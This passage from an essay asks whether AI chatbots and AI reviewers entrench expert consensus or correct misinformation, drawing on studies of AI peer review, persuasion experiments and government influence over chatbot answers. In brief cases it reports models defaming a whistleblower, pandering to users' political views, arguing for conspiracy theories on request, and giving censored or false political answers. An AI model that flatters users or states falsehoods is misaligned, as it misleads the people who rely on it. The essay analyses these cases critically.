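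A model may also mark a dissenter down for where she works. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from a leading journal and attributed them to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two little-known public universities nearby. The less famous affiliations lowered the quality score by about 1 per cent when the model acted as an editor and by 0.6 per cent as a reviewer. They also raised the rate at which it recommended rejection from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, though that result was statistically fragile. These effects are small, but all ten papers were good enough to be published, and Howell and colleagues expect affiliation to matter more for borderline work. They had no human reviewers for comparison, and other experiments have found that people favour famous institutions too. Hiding authors' names from a model may not be enough to prevent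 this bias, because GPT-4o-mini identified who had really written six of the ten papers until the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

Funders have been slower than conferences to use AI. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to identify proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and human experts then quickly check the lowest-scoring ones, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). The human check matters because a model can disagree badly with a committee. In a study of a national funding programme, *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), a language-model screen excluded more than half of the proposals that the committee eventually chose. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested models on six British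 proposals and found that most of the models' feedback was valid but tended to focus on compliance with the rules.

None of these studies compared how models and people treat a correct paper that contradicts its field's consensus. They show that AI reviewers have preferences that could hurt a dissenter, but not that she would do worse with AI reviewers than with human ones.

### Misinformation labels and reputations

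The evidence is thinnest for the two most severe penalties. The nearest precedent for wrongly labeling a claim as misinformation predates chatbots. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May because investigators were still looking into the virus's origin. People wrote that rule, but Facebook relied partly on software to find posts that broke its rules. A language model could apply such a rule to far more text, including private drafts, though there seems to be no documented case of a language model suppressing a scientific claim that proved correct.

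Models have damaged the reputations of people who challenged an institution, at least by accident. In 2023 ChatGPT told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. Hood had reported the bribery. He was not a scientific dissenter, and the model probably confused him with the culprits because their names appeared in the same articles. Dissenters are exposed to this kind of mistake because much of what others write about them is criticism.

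### Five reviewers or one

A model that is no harsher than a typical human reviewer could still do more harm if everyone uses it. Suppose any one reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of dismissing a correct but unorthodox claim. If the dissenter sends it to five journals, each with one reviewer who decides independently, the chance that all five dismiss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If all five reviewers rely on the same verdict from an equally harsh model, that chance is 60 per cent.

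The shared model is worse for the dissenter only because she needs just one of the five reviewers to say yes. Her chance of success would be very different if the five decided together as one panel.

| What she needs | Five independent reviewers | Five reviewers using one model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one acceptance | 92% | 40% |
| A majority | 32% | 40% |
| Unanimous acceptance | 1% | 40% |

Reviewers' reliance on the same AI model harms a dissenter most where she can try again elsewhere, as she can with journals and private funders. On a panel that requires agreement, independent reviewers are more likely to stop her than reviewers who share a model.

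The figure of 8 per cent is also too low for human reviewers, because they are not fully independent. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers was about 0.2. One simple way to model this is to assume that all five reviewers give the same verdict on a fifth of claims and decide independently on the rest. All five then dismiss the correct claim 18 per cent of the time.

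AI reviewers can also differ. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into astrophysics papers and compared which errors different AI systems caught. The correlation between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. If their verdicts on unorthodox claims were equally correlated, five different systems would all dismiss the correct claim between 18 and 36 per cent of the time. That is much better than 60 per cent, and the lower figure is no worse than for people. But judging an unwelcome idea is a different task from catching an error, and systems that learned the same consensus may agree more when they judge the idea.

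Kim and colleagues found much more overlap among AI reviewers than among people. They collected human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, had three leading models review the same papers, and asked 45 scientists to judge the individual criticisms. Pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for two human reviewers. This is partly because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, while people averaged almost nine, and short lists of the most obvious problems are more likely to match. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticism, so most of the danger comes from replacing the whole panel. Asking one model to play several reviewers may not help, since a "council" of invented experts in Thorne's study did no better than a single review.

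Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) describe the general version of this problem in *Picking on the Same Person*. They call it *systemic failure* when every decision-maker fails the same person, as when every employer rejects one applicant. To measure it, they divide its observed rate by the rate expected if decisions were independent. A ratio of 1 means that sharing makes no difference. In the example of the five journals, the ratio is 60 per cent divided by 7.8 per cent, or about 7.7.

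Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components raises the ratio. When small prediction models learned from the same loan or census records, instead of separate samples from the same source, the ratio generally rose. The models were no less accurate, so an audit that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Building on a shared large model had mixed effects. In tests with photographs, models that started from a shared base failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Journals that use the same company's model therefore won't necessarily reject the same papers, especially if each adapts it differently. These experiments used much simpler systems than today's chatbots. Bommasani and colleagues also note that rejection by everyone is sometimes fair.

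### Why some filtering is needed

Most challenges to an expert consensus are wrong, and experts cannot study them all. Suppose 10 of 1,010 challenges are right. A filter that stops 95 per cent of the wrong ones and 60 per cent of the right ones lets through 50 wrong and 4 right. Experts with time to study 54 challenges would then find four correct ones. If they picked 54 at random from the original 1,010, they would find an average of about 0.5. Even a filter that rejects most correct challenges can therefore greatly increase the number that experts find.

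The filter stops six of the ten correct claims, and how many of those are lost depends heavily on whether they can be submitted elsewhere. If five journals use the same filter, all five reject the same six. If each journal has its own independent filter of the same quality, and every claim goes to all five, about nine of the ten correct claims get through at least one journal, but so do about 226 of the wrong ones.

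Experts would then have to study about 235 claims instead of 54, or roughly 35 more for each additional correct one. If each claim took £100,000 to investigate, an extra discovery would cost about £3.5 million. That would be worth paying to learn the cause of stomach ulcers, but not to make a minor correction to a textbook. Anyone defending a strict shared filter therefore has to show both that most dissenters are wrong and that the mistakes they might correct are not very harmful.

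Disagreement among human reviewers provides some of these second chances by accident. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted, as Kim and colleagues recount. This inconsistency is unfair to authors, but it gives a dissenter whose paper is rejected a chance of success with a different committee. A consistent model would treat authors more equally but remove that chance.

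### Help for outsiders

AI could also help a dissenter get past the filter. One without colleagues in the field can ask a chatbot to find relevant papers, look for mistakes in her argument and make her writing clearer. It will also respond in detail to an argument that a busy professor would not read. Its criticism may be good. In Kim's study, 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's points were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, though all three models in the study made more factual mistakes than that reviewer.

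It can also be useful that an AI is less bound by a field's habits. The scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers ignored what a subfield accepts as normal. Such reviews are irritating, but a reviewer like that might have taken the early reports of stomach bacteria seriously. Models may also pay more attention to people without connections. In Liu's experiment, 7 to 10 per cent of the human authors' citations went to themselves or recent collaborators, compared with less than 2 per cent of the models'.

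Outsiders have succeeded with AI in at least two documented cases, though neither overturned an expert consensus. In 2023 the American television programme *Today* reported on a mother whose son had seen 17 doctors over three years about chronic pain. She typed his scan results into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord, and a neurosurgeon confirmed it. The doctors had missed a recognised condition. Early in 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, neither of them a professional mathematician, used GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing program called Aristotle to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős, about which nobody had held a mistaken view. Software can check such a proof line by line, so the author's reputation hardly matters, but most scientific disputes lack anything like a proof checker.

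Dissenters who are wrong can get the same help from a chatbot. Clear prose and a full list of references used to be weak signs that an author had done some work, but a chatbot can now supply both to anyone. AI reviewers may even reward its use. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they preferred papers written by language models. But when people judged the 15 pairs of papers with the largest gaps in score, they chose the human-written paper 57 per cent of the time and the AI-written one 33 per cent.

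More submissions also make filters more necessary, and Thorne and colleagues warn that AI-assisted grant proposals are already outpacing human reviewers. If AI raised the number of wrong challenges in the earlier example from 1,000 to 10,000 and the number of right ones from 10 to 20, the same filter would pass 500 wrong challenges and 8 right ones. Fewer than one in sixty of the claims reaching experts would be correct, down from about one in fourteen.

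### Telling a dissenter from a crank

How much harm a filter does depends on whether it can distinguish a well-evidenced dissenter from a crank. A well-evidenced dissenter can say what result would prove her wrong, and other people can repeat her observations, whereas a crank keeps the claim whatever the results. Marshall met this standard in 1984, because other laboratories could look for his bacterium and find it, but Duesberg did not, because he kept his claim after the evidence had contradicted it.

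*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that models are poorly placed to tell a serious dissenter from a crank. Scientists decide whom to trust partly by meeting one another and hearing how specialists talk, and little of this appears in a model's training text. To show the danger, the researchers built customised chatbots that drew on fringe writing about gravitational waves and a physical constant, and these gave misleading answers. This shows that someone can easily set up a model to support cranks, but not that an ordinary model would mistake a crank for a serious dissenter.

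It is also unclear how much the missing social knowledge would help. Scientists who relied on it in the 1980s would have trusted Duesberg more than Marshall, whose credentials were much weaker. If Howell's results are typical, models seem to favor famous institutions somewhat, which would have misled them in the same way. A model that looked only at the evidence might do better, but in the UNESCO study even the strongest models often misjudged whether new evidence supported a claim.

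Researchers cannot learn how AI would treat a correct dissenter by asking current models about Marshall and Duesberg, because the models' training data includes how both disputes ended. They could instead train a model only on text from before 1984 and show it both men's early arguments. Duesberg's date from 1987, so they would be new to the model. Researchers could also ask today's models to rate claims that are still in dispute, record the answers, and wait for the evidence, which could take years.

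## Comparison with search engines, media and misinformation

Most people who use chatbots ask everyday questions, such as whether a rash is serious or a news story is true, rather than using them to review papers or award grants. Without a chatbot, they would have asked somebody else. Sceptics of the entrenchment argument think it fails because it ignores these alternatives. A mother who trusts a chatbot will sometimes believe an expert's mistake, but she might otherwise have believed a video by someone selling supplements. If the chatbot is wrong less often than such videos, she and everyone she repeats the answer to are better off.

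### Williams's case for chatbots

In his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to everyone else, and that language models move it back towards experts. In his view, social media helped populism mainly by showing voters opinions that elites had kept out of the established media, including xenophobia, conspiracy theories and quack science.

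Williams also gives a commercial reason to expect models to stay accurate. In a passage quoted by the columnist Roper in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), he argues that companies hoping to profit from "expert-level intelligence" have little reason to build partisan or misinformed systems, which could also damage their reputations and get them sued. Social media companies, by contrast, profit from whatever holds people's attention.

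This incentive rewards only the accuracy that customers and courts can recognise. A company whose chatbot repeated the Academy's peanut advice in 2003 would have lost no customers over it. If the chatbot had contradicted the Academy and a child had then had a severe reaction, the company could have expected a lawsuit. Commercial pressure therefore protects people from quackery much better than from expert error.

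Williams thinks chatbots may also be better than experts at explaining expert opinion. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, which would have gathered facts scientifically and explained them to citizens and policymakers. A chatbot can answer each person's questions, and it does not lose patience with sceptics or talk down to them.

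He concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that AI might reduce epistemic diversity in society. He therefore accepts premise 3 and much of premise 2. The remaining question is whether chatbots prevent more error than they prolong.

Hanania (2026), in *Will AI kill off populism?*, expects public debate to become less conspiratorial as AI takes over more of it, partly because models favour sources that elites consider credible. People worried about entrenchment agree that models favour these sources, which is why they worry. Roper praises Williams's essay but objects that the public would be exchanging media owners for AI owners with even less interest in challenging the powerful.

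### Media that draw opinion together

Williams builds on an idea from the journalist Dylan Matthews's *Pro-social media*. Matthews calls some media "diverging" because they give people more varied accounts of the world than they had before. The printing press did this in sixteenth-century Europe, partly by letting scholars compare texts side by side and notice contradictions. He calls other media "converging", and his main example is American television news. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts.

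Matthews thinks chatbots are a converging medium because a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. He describes an argument on X about a video of an immigration agent shooting a woman in her car. Users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, even though Musk's own company built it, and this displeased many of the conservatives in the discussion. Matthews says Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

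Matthews recognises that television is an awkward precedent for the hope that convergence will be good for knowledge. The networks relied heavily on official sources, and in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, a reporter could say the same things on air without trouble. The case concerned a moral question more than a factual one, but it shows that a few gatekeepers can keep out an opinion that later becomes ordinary, though here they did not keep it out for long.

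Matthews worries most about sycophancy. He suspects that it seriously distorts answers only for a minority of users, after long conversations, but says he does not know. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* describes a more deliberate cause of divergence, in which developers train a model to learn each user's tastes, values and background knowledge and repackage information to suit them. If they succeed, chatbots will do less to restore a shared picture of the world, but they will also be less likely to give everyone the same expert mistake.

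### The *Financial Times* experiment

In his *Financial Times* column of 28 March 2026, Burn-Murdoch used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views, to examine whether chatbots pull opinion towards the centre. He concluded that they nudge people from extreme positions towards moderate ones that are closer to expert opinion. He classed ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right.

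James Rosen-Birch describes the method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had a language model play the users rather than studying real ones. He told half of these simulated users what to believe, based on the survey, and gave the other half no instructions. They discussed political subjects with the main chatbots. To estimate each user's final opinion, he took a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 per cent) and the chatbot's response (20 per cent).

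This averaging produces convergence almost automatically. Suppose one user starts at 90 on a 100-point scale and another at 10, and the chatbot answers 50 to both. The formula puts them at 82 and 18, so the gap falls from 80 points to 64. If the chatbot flatters them, answering 80 to the first and 20 to the second, the gap still narrows, to 76. It would stay the same only if the chatbot's answers were as far apart as the users. The experiment is therefore evidence that chatbots give more moderate answers than many voters would, but not that voters then change their minds.

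Rosen-Birch mainly objects that the 20 per cent weight has no basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science* of AI persuasion, but the models in that study were told to persuade people, and its results do not support a uniform shift of that size. Rosen-Birch also doubts that one model's effect on another model's answer shows how a person would react, since models tend to be agreeable.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, criticizes the other half of Burn-Murdoch's column for offering no evidence that social media is populist. That seems too harsh, because Language Log credits the column with some evidence on this from the survey.

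Even if chatbots pull people towards the centre, expert opinion sometimes lies elsewhere. On many scientific questions, nearly all researchers hold a view that only part of the public shares. A model can also look moderate on average when its answers are strongly left-wing on one issue and strongly right-wing on another.

The preprint *AI Pandering* seems to contradict Burn-Murdoch. In its experiments, language models simulated users with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. The effect was strongest with the most extreme users.

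Both results could be true. The flattering chatbot in the example above moves a long way towards each user but is still more moderate than either of them, so it could draw them somewhat closer together. But neither study can show what real people end up believing, because both relied on simulated users.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that chatbots can correct people's false beliefs comes from an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. About a quarter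 of the believers no longer thought the theory more likely true than false. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and the rest true.

Later experiments by the same group and others suggest why the conversations worked. They reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so people were not simply deferring to a machine. When the researchers told the model to persuade without using facts or evidence, most of the effect disappeared. These results fit Williams's claim that models help by answering each person's own doubts.

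In experiments reported in 2026, Costello and colleagues asked GPT-4o to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. It raised belief about as much when arguing for the theories as it lowered belief when arguing against them. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, so the truth seems to have some advantage.

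That advantage offers little protection when experts are wrong, because the model would classify their mistake as accurate information. In the 2024 experiment, the model did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments, but historians already accept that those happened. A more relevant test would use a claim that experts reject and that later proves true. If a model had answered a mother's doubts about the peanut advice in 2003 by citing the Academy and the immunology of the day, it might well have talked her out of a correct suspicion.

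The experiment also provides little evidence of how many people chatbots will reach. Its participants were paid to discuss their beliefs with an AI, and someone who distrusts official sources may never start such a conversation. The two-month follow-up is fairly short, given that shifts in policy opinions mostly faded within ten months.

### How much misinformation there was to replace

The sceptical reply is strongest if people's other sources are very bad, and many people think they are. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay cite a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people worried about AI being used to create fake content, and a survey of AI researchers in which 86 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information. Simon and Altay think these fears go beyond the evidence. In 2023, they and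 Hugo Mercier argued that producing more false content does not mean more people will see or believe it, because demand for it is limited.

Nir Grinberg and colleagues studied American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 1 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sites. A 2024 review in *Nature* by Ceren Budak and colleagues concluded that most people see little false and inflammatory content online, and that exposure is concentrated among a small group who look for it.

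Williams himself is sceptical about how much harm social media has done. His Asterisk essay *Scapegoating the Algorithm* starts from survey findings, such as that 20 per cent of Americans think vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, and questions the popular explanation that social media is to blame. If he is right, replacing social media with chatbots would remove fewer false beliefs than his later essay might suggest.

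The economist Noah Smith takes a darker view of social media in Noahpinion's *Save us, Digital Cronkite!*, where he hopes AI will make public debate more reasonable. But one of the papers he cites only partly supports him. In eight studies with 8,434 participants, Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen found that people who are hostile in political discussions online are just as hostile offline, but more people see their hostility online. A chatbot could spare readers from hostile people, but it would not make those people less hostile.

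If most people see little misinformation, their other sources are better than the sceptical reply assumes, and they gain less by switching to a chatbot. The few who see a lot of it would gain most, but they may be the least willing to switch. Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than change them. However, the research mostly counts content from known unreliable sites, so it misses the honest mistakes of relatives, teachers and tired doctors, which are probably a more common source of bad advice about feeding babies.

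### Four kinds of source

Chatbots differ from older sources in ways that an error rate does not capture. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| | Independent gatekeepers | Competing sources in view | Response to a challenge | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | A few companies | Few, unless the user asks or opens the links | Immediate and detailed | Days with web search, often months without |
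| Search engines | One dominant company, but many websites | Several on the first page | None, though the user can search again | Days or weeks, while old pages stay online |
| Broadcast news | Few (three networks in 1960s America) | Those that editors choose to include | None | The next bulletin, which many viewers miss |
| Social media | A few platforms, but millions of writers | Many, of very mixed quality | Quick, but from anybody | Minutes in the replies, though the error keeps circulating |

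Search engines weaken the claim that chatbots have created a new bottleneck for information. A US federal judge found in 2024 that Google handled nearly 90 per cent of American general searches, so one company already decided which pages appeared first in most American searches. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group language models with print and internet search as ways to use information that others have gathered, and on this view chatbots continue an old trend.

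Google selects pages that other people have written, while a chatbot writes the answer itself. This difference matters most when the pages disagree. Suppose eight of the ten results for a search about peanuts repeat the official advice and two question it. A parent who glances at the results can see that there is a dispute, even if she has never heard of it. A chatbot that summarises the same ten pages may give her only the official advice. Models' answers have been measured as less varied than Google's results, which suggests that some of this loss is real.

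How much search engines expose people to disagreement depends on whether people look at the results. When the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 per cent of visits to results pages without an AI summary and 8 per cent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary about 1 per cent of the time. The summaries did not necessarily cause the whole difference, because the searches that produced them may have been of a different kind. Even without a summary, most visits ended without a click. People can still notice a disagreement from the headlines, although Roper reports that Google has begun testing a feature that rewrites them.

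Ten search results can also suggest more variety than there is. In 2003, many of the top pages about peanuts would have come from hospitals and parenting magazines that took their advice from the Academy, so the ten results might have amounted to little more than one independent source.

Readers can at least see who wrote each page. They may discount a page that sells supplements, or give more weight to one from a hospital. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge. One difficulty is that a chatbot can state a well-tested fact and a guess in the same tone.

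Chatbots have their clearest advantage when someone wants to argue back. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, gives the example of Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 remedy. When people questioned him in a television debate, he replied that he was a doctor and a scientist. Viewers could not press him further, but they could ask a chatbot what the trials had found. Page expects AI to weaken experts' authority over laypeople, almost the opposite of what Williams predicts.

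When a chatbot's answer leaves out disagreement, a user can also ask a follow-up question about who disputes the advice and why, but she has to suspect a dispute first. The two dissenting links would have given the parent a reason to ask, but the chatbot's summary might not have.

Chatbots spread corrections faster than social media, but only once experts have admitted the mistake. Social media spreads corrections poorly because old rumours keep circulating, but it may sometimes push experts to admit a mistake sooner. During 2020, several aerosol researchers argued on Twitter that COVID-19 was airborne, and they reached journalists and the public while the WHO still disagreed. Twitter's openness helped them do this, but it also helped people selling false cures.

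### When deference stops paying

An invented example shows how much entrenchment would cancel the benefit of better answers. Suppose 100 new factual questions arise every year. Experts are wrong on 5 and people's other sources on 20, and every error lasts ten years before someone corrects it.

A person who relies on the other sources picks up 20 errors a year and keeps each for ten years, so in the long run she holds 200. Someone who defers to experts through a chatbot picks up 5 a year, so he holds 50 if he also keeps each for ten years. He would hold 200 if deference made each error last 40 years. Deference therefore leaves him with fewer errors unless it makes expert errors last at least four times as long.

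This is a generous margin, but it assumes that everyone defers. Entrenchment also affects people who never use a chatbot, because they pick up expert errors from doctors and newspapers. Suppose 5 of the 20 errors from people's other sources are the experts' own, and the other 15 are rumours and misunderstandings that still last ten years. If a share *d* of people defer, the average person holds 5*T* + 150(1 − *d*) errors. Setting this equal to 200 gives a break-even lifetime for expert errors of 10 + 30*d* years. If half of people defer, the benefit disappears once expert errors last 25 years, because the other half suffer from the longer-lived errors without getting better answers. But with fewer people deferring, the lifetime of expert errors would probably increase less.

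The calculation also treats 1,000 people making the same mistake as no worse than 1,000 people making different ones. If each shared error instead does *m* times as much harm as an unshared one, and everyone still defers, the break-even lifetime is 40/*m* when none of the old errors were shared. It is 10 + 30/*m* when everyone already shared the experts' 5 errors before AI.

| Harm of a shared error, relative to a scattered one | Break-even if no old errors were shared | Break-even if expert errors were already shared |
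|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40 years | 40 years |
| Twice | 20 years | 25 years |
| Four times | 10 years | 17.5 years |
| Ten times | 4 years | 13 years |

In the middle column, deference does net harm once shared errors are more than four times as bad, even if it doesn't make any error last longer. In the right-hand column, the break-even lifetime never falls below ten years because deference creates no new shared errors. Critics of AI who stress the danger of everyone being wrong together are implicitly using the middle column. The right-hand column is more accurate for the peanut advice, which most American paediatricians already gave.

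The value of *m* depends on the mistake. A child with a peanut allergy is no worse off if other children have one too, so *m* is close to 1. It is higher for an infectious disease. If one family wrongly believes that a virus is not airborne, its neighbours' masks and open windows still give it some protection, but not if they make the same mistake. Shared errors are also harder to discover, but that harm is already included in the longer lifetime *T*.

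The result depends most on what each person would have consulted instead of AI. If someone's other sources are wrong on 40 per cent of questions, deferring to AI benefits him until expert errors last 80 years, provided that errors many people share are no worse than scattered ones. The pregnant patient would have asked a paediatrician who followed the Academy. If the paediatrician's answers are wrong on the same 5 per cent of questions as the chatbot's, she gains no accuracy by switching, and she is worse off if expert errors last any longer.

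## Governments and the choice of authoritative institutions

An official position can change because a new minister wants it to, a possibility the comparisons so far have left out by treating expert errors as honest mistakes. If AI developers have their systems give the recognised authority's answer, whoever runs that authority can change what hundreds of millions of people read by editing one web page. Whoever decides which bodies count as authorities can do the same by editing a list. Neither has to persuade any researchers. A minister who rewrote a health agency's advice in 2003 still needed doctors, teachers and journalists to pass it on, and some of them would have refused.

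Governments can influence AI answers in at least four ways. They can change what an official body publishes, impose legal duties on AI companies, attach conditions to their own purchases of AI, or shape the text that models learn from.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told parents that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) also said there was no known link between any vaccine ingredient and autism. On 19 November, the agency reversed its position at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whom CNN's Koda describes as a longtime anti-vaccine activist. The revised version of *Autism and Vaccines* says that the evidence does not support a flat denial that vaccines cause autism, on the grounds that research has yet to exclude a causal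 role for the vaccines given to infants.

Part of the revised text is accurate. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine much more thoroughly, and the agency concedes that reviewers found strong evidence of no association. But no vaccine could meet a standard that requires studies to rule out every possibility of harm. The agency also uses evidence selectively. It mentions a large Danish study that found no increased risk from aluminium in vaccines, then singles out a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in one group of children, taken from the supplementary tables. A study of dozens of conditions in several groups will usually produce a few such results by chance.

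The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people, had found no link. The WHO reaffirmed that conclusion in December. The chair of the Academy's infectious disease committee told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he did not know whether people could still trust the CDC.

The heading on the CDC's page still reads "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. A footnote attributes this to an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. According to KFF Health News, Cassidy cast the deciding committee vote for Kennedy's confirmation after saying he had secured a promise that the CDC would keep such statements. Politicians had therefore bargained over the wording months before the revision. A program that read only the heading would now get the opposite answer from one that read the text below it.

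Kennedy was a dissenter for many years before he took charge of the institution he had criticised. The expert consensus did not change when the institution's position did. Deference to the CDC would once have suppressed this dissenting claim, but it would now spread the claim and make it harder to challenge.

### How chatbots handle a changed position

No published study seems to compare ordinary chatbots' answers before and after the revision. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a study of five chatbots that included questions about vaccines, but the study took place in February 2025, so it could supply only the earlier answers. The revision's effect probably depends on where a chatbot gets its information. One that relies on its training text may repeat the old position, which appears there in many articles and textbooks, whereas one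 that searches the web may find the new page and treat it as current.

The closest test involved a chatbot limited to official sources. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, which uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions from about 29,000 government websites. Céline Gounder, a doctor and journalist, put 37 questions to it for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. When she asked about vaccines and autism, the chatbot warned her that CDC pages were inconsistent. It quoted the revised page alongside others that still report no link, and mentioned that health officials in New York and Colorado disputed the new wording. The answer was fair, but the chatbot could give it only because the government had not edited every page.

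The chatbot did worse on the hepatitis B vaccine. In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending the vaccine for every newborn, after a vote by an advisory committee whose 17 members Kennedy had dismissed and replaced. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended the change, restoring the earlier recommendation. Gounder asked about newborns in three different ways, and each time the chatbot gave the December advice without mentioning the court. It had told her that it gives priority to the agency in charge of a programme, and after that to the most recent official source. Giving priority to recent sources shortens *S*, the time a correction takes to spread, but politically imposed changes then spread just as fast.

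Gounder could at least see that the answers came from the government. People who know the source can discount it, and many Americans do. A survey reported in TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* found that about half of adults trusted the CDC's advice in 2025, down from 75 per cent in 2022. A chatbot that stated the new position as fact, without naming the CDC, would deprive readers of the information they need to discount it.

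### Legal duties on AI companies

China regulates AI answers directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch.

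A technical standard issued in 2024, which became a national standard the following year, set numerical thresholds for these duties. A company must compile at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company must also compile at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so a company cannot comply by having its model avoid politics altogether.

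Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time and the American models less than 3 per cent. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was one. This is an extreme case of model deference, because the reply used a lack of official information as a reason to doubt a well-documented fact.

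The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. The Chinese model that refused least often was the only one from before the measures took effect, though its academic origins may have mattered too. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Most of these questions concern politics, but official positions on health can be protected in the same way. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek repeats official positions on public health and answered a question about past failings by citing the country's achievements. In early 2020 the Chinese authorities said there was no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, while stopping doctors from sharing evidence that it did. A company with a legal duty to protect the nation's image would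 have had good reason to make its model repeat that claim.

European guidance on official sources is much narrower and leaves companies more choice. In March 2024 the European Commission recommended that very large online platforms and search engines base AI-generated information about voting, as far as possible, on reliable sources such as electoral authorities. Its election guidelines also recommended that they suggest users check answers against authoritative sources. A company may use other methods if it can show that they work as well. Electoral authorities are also an unusually safe choice because they run the vote and largely decide matters such as where people can vote. The Academy, by contrast, could be wrong in advising against peanuts because it had no such control over whether they were dangerous.

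### Conditions on government purchases

The US government has used its purchasing power instead of regulating chatbots for the general public. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful, prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the breach must pay for removing the model.

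Few people would object to either principle as worded. But the order does not name anyone to decide what is true or neutral, so in practice the agency buying the model does. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts of a destructive ideology, although social scientists have studied both extensively. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

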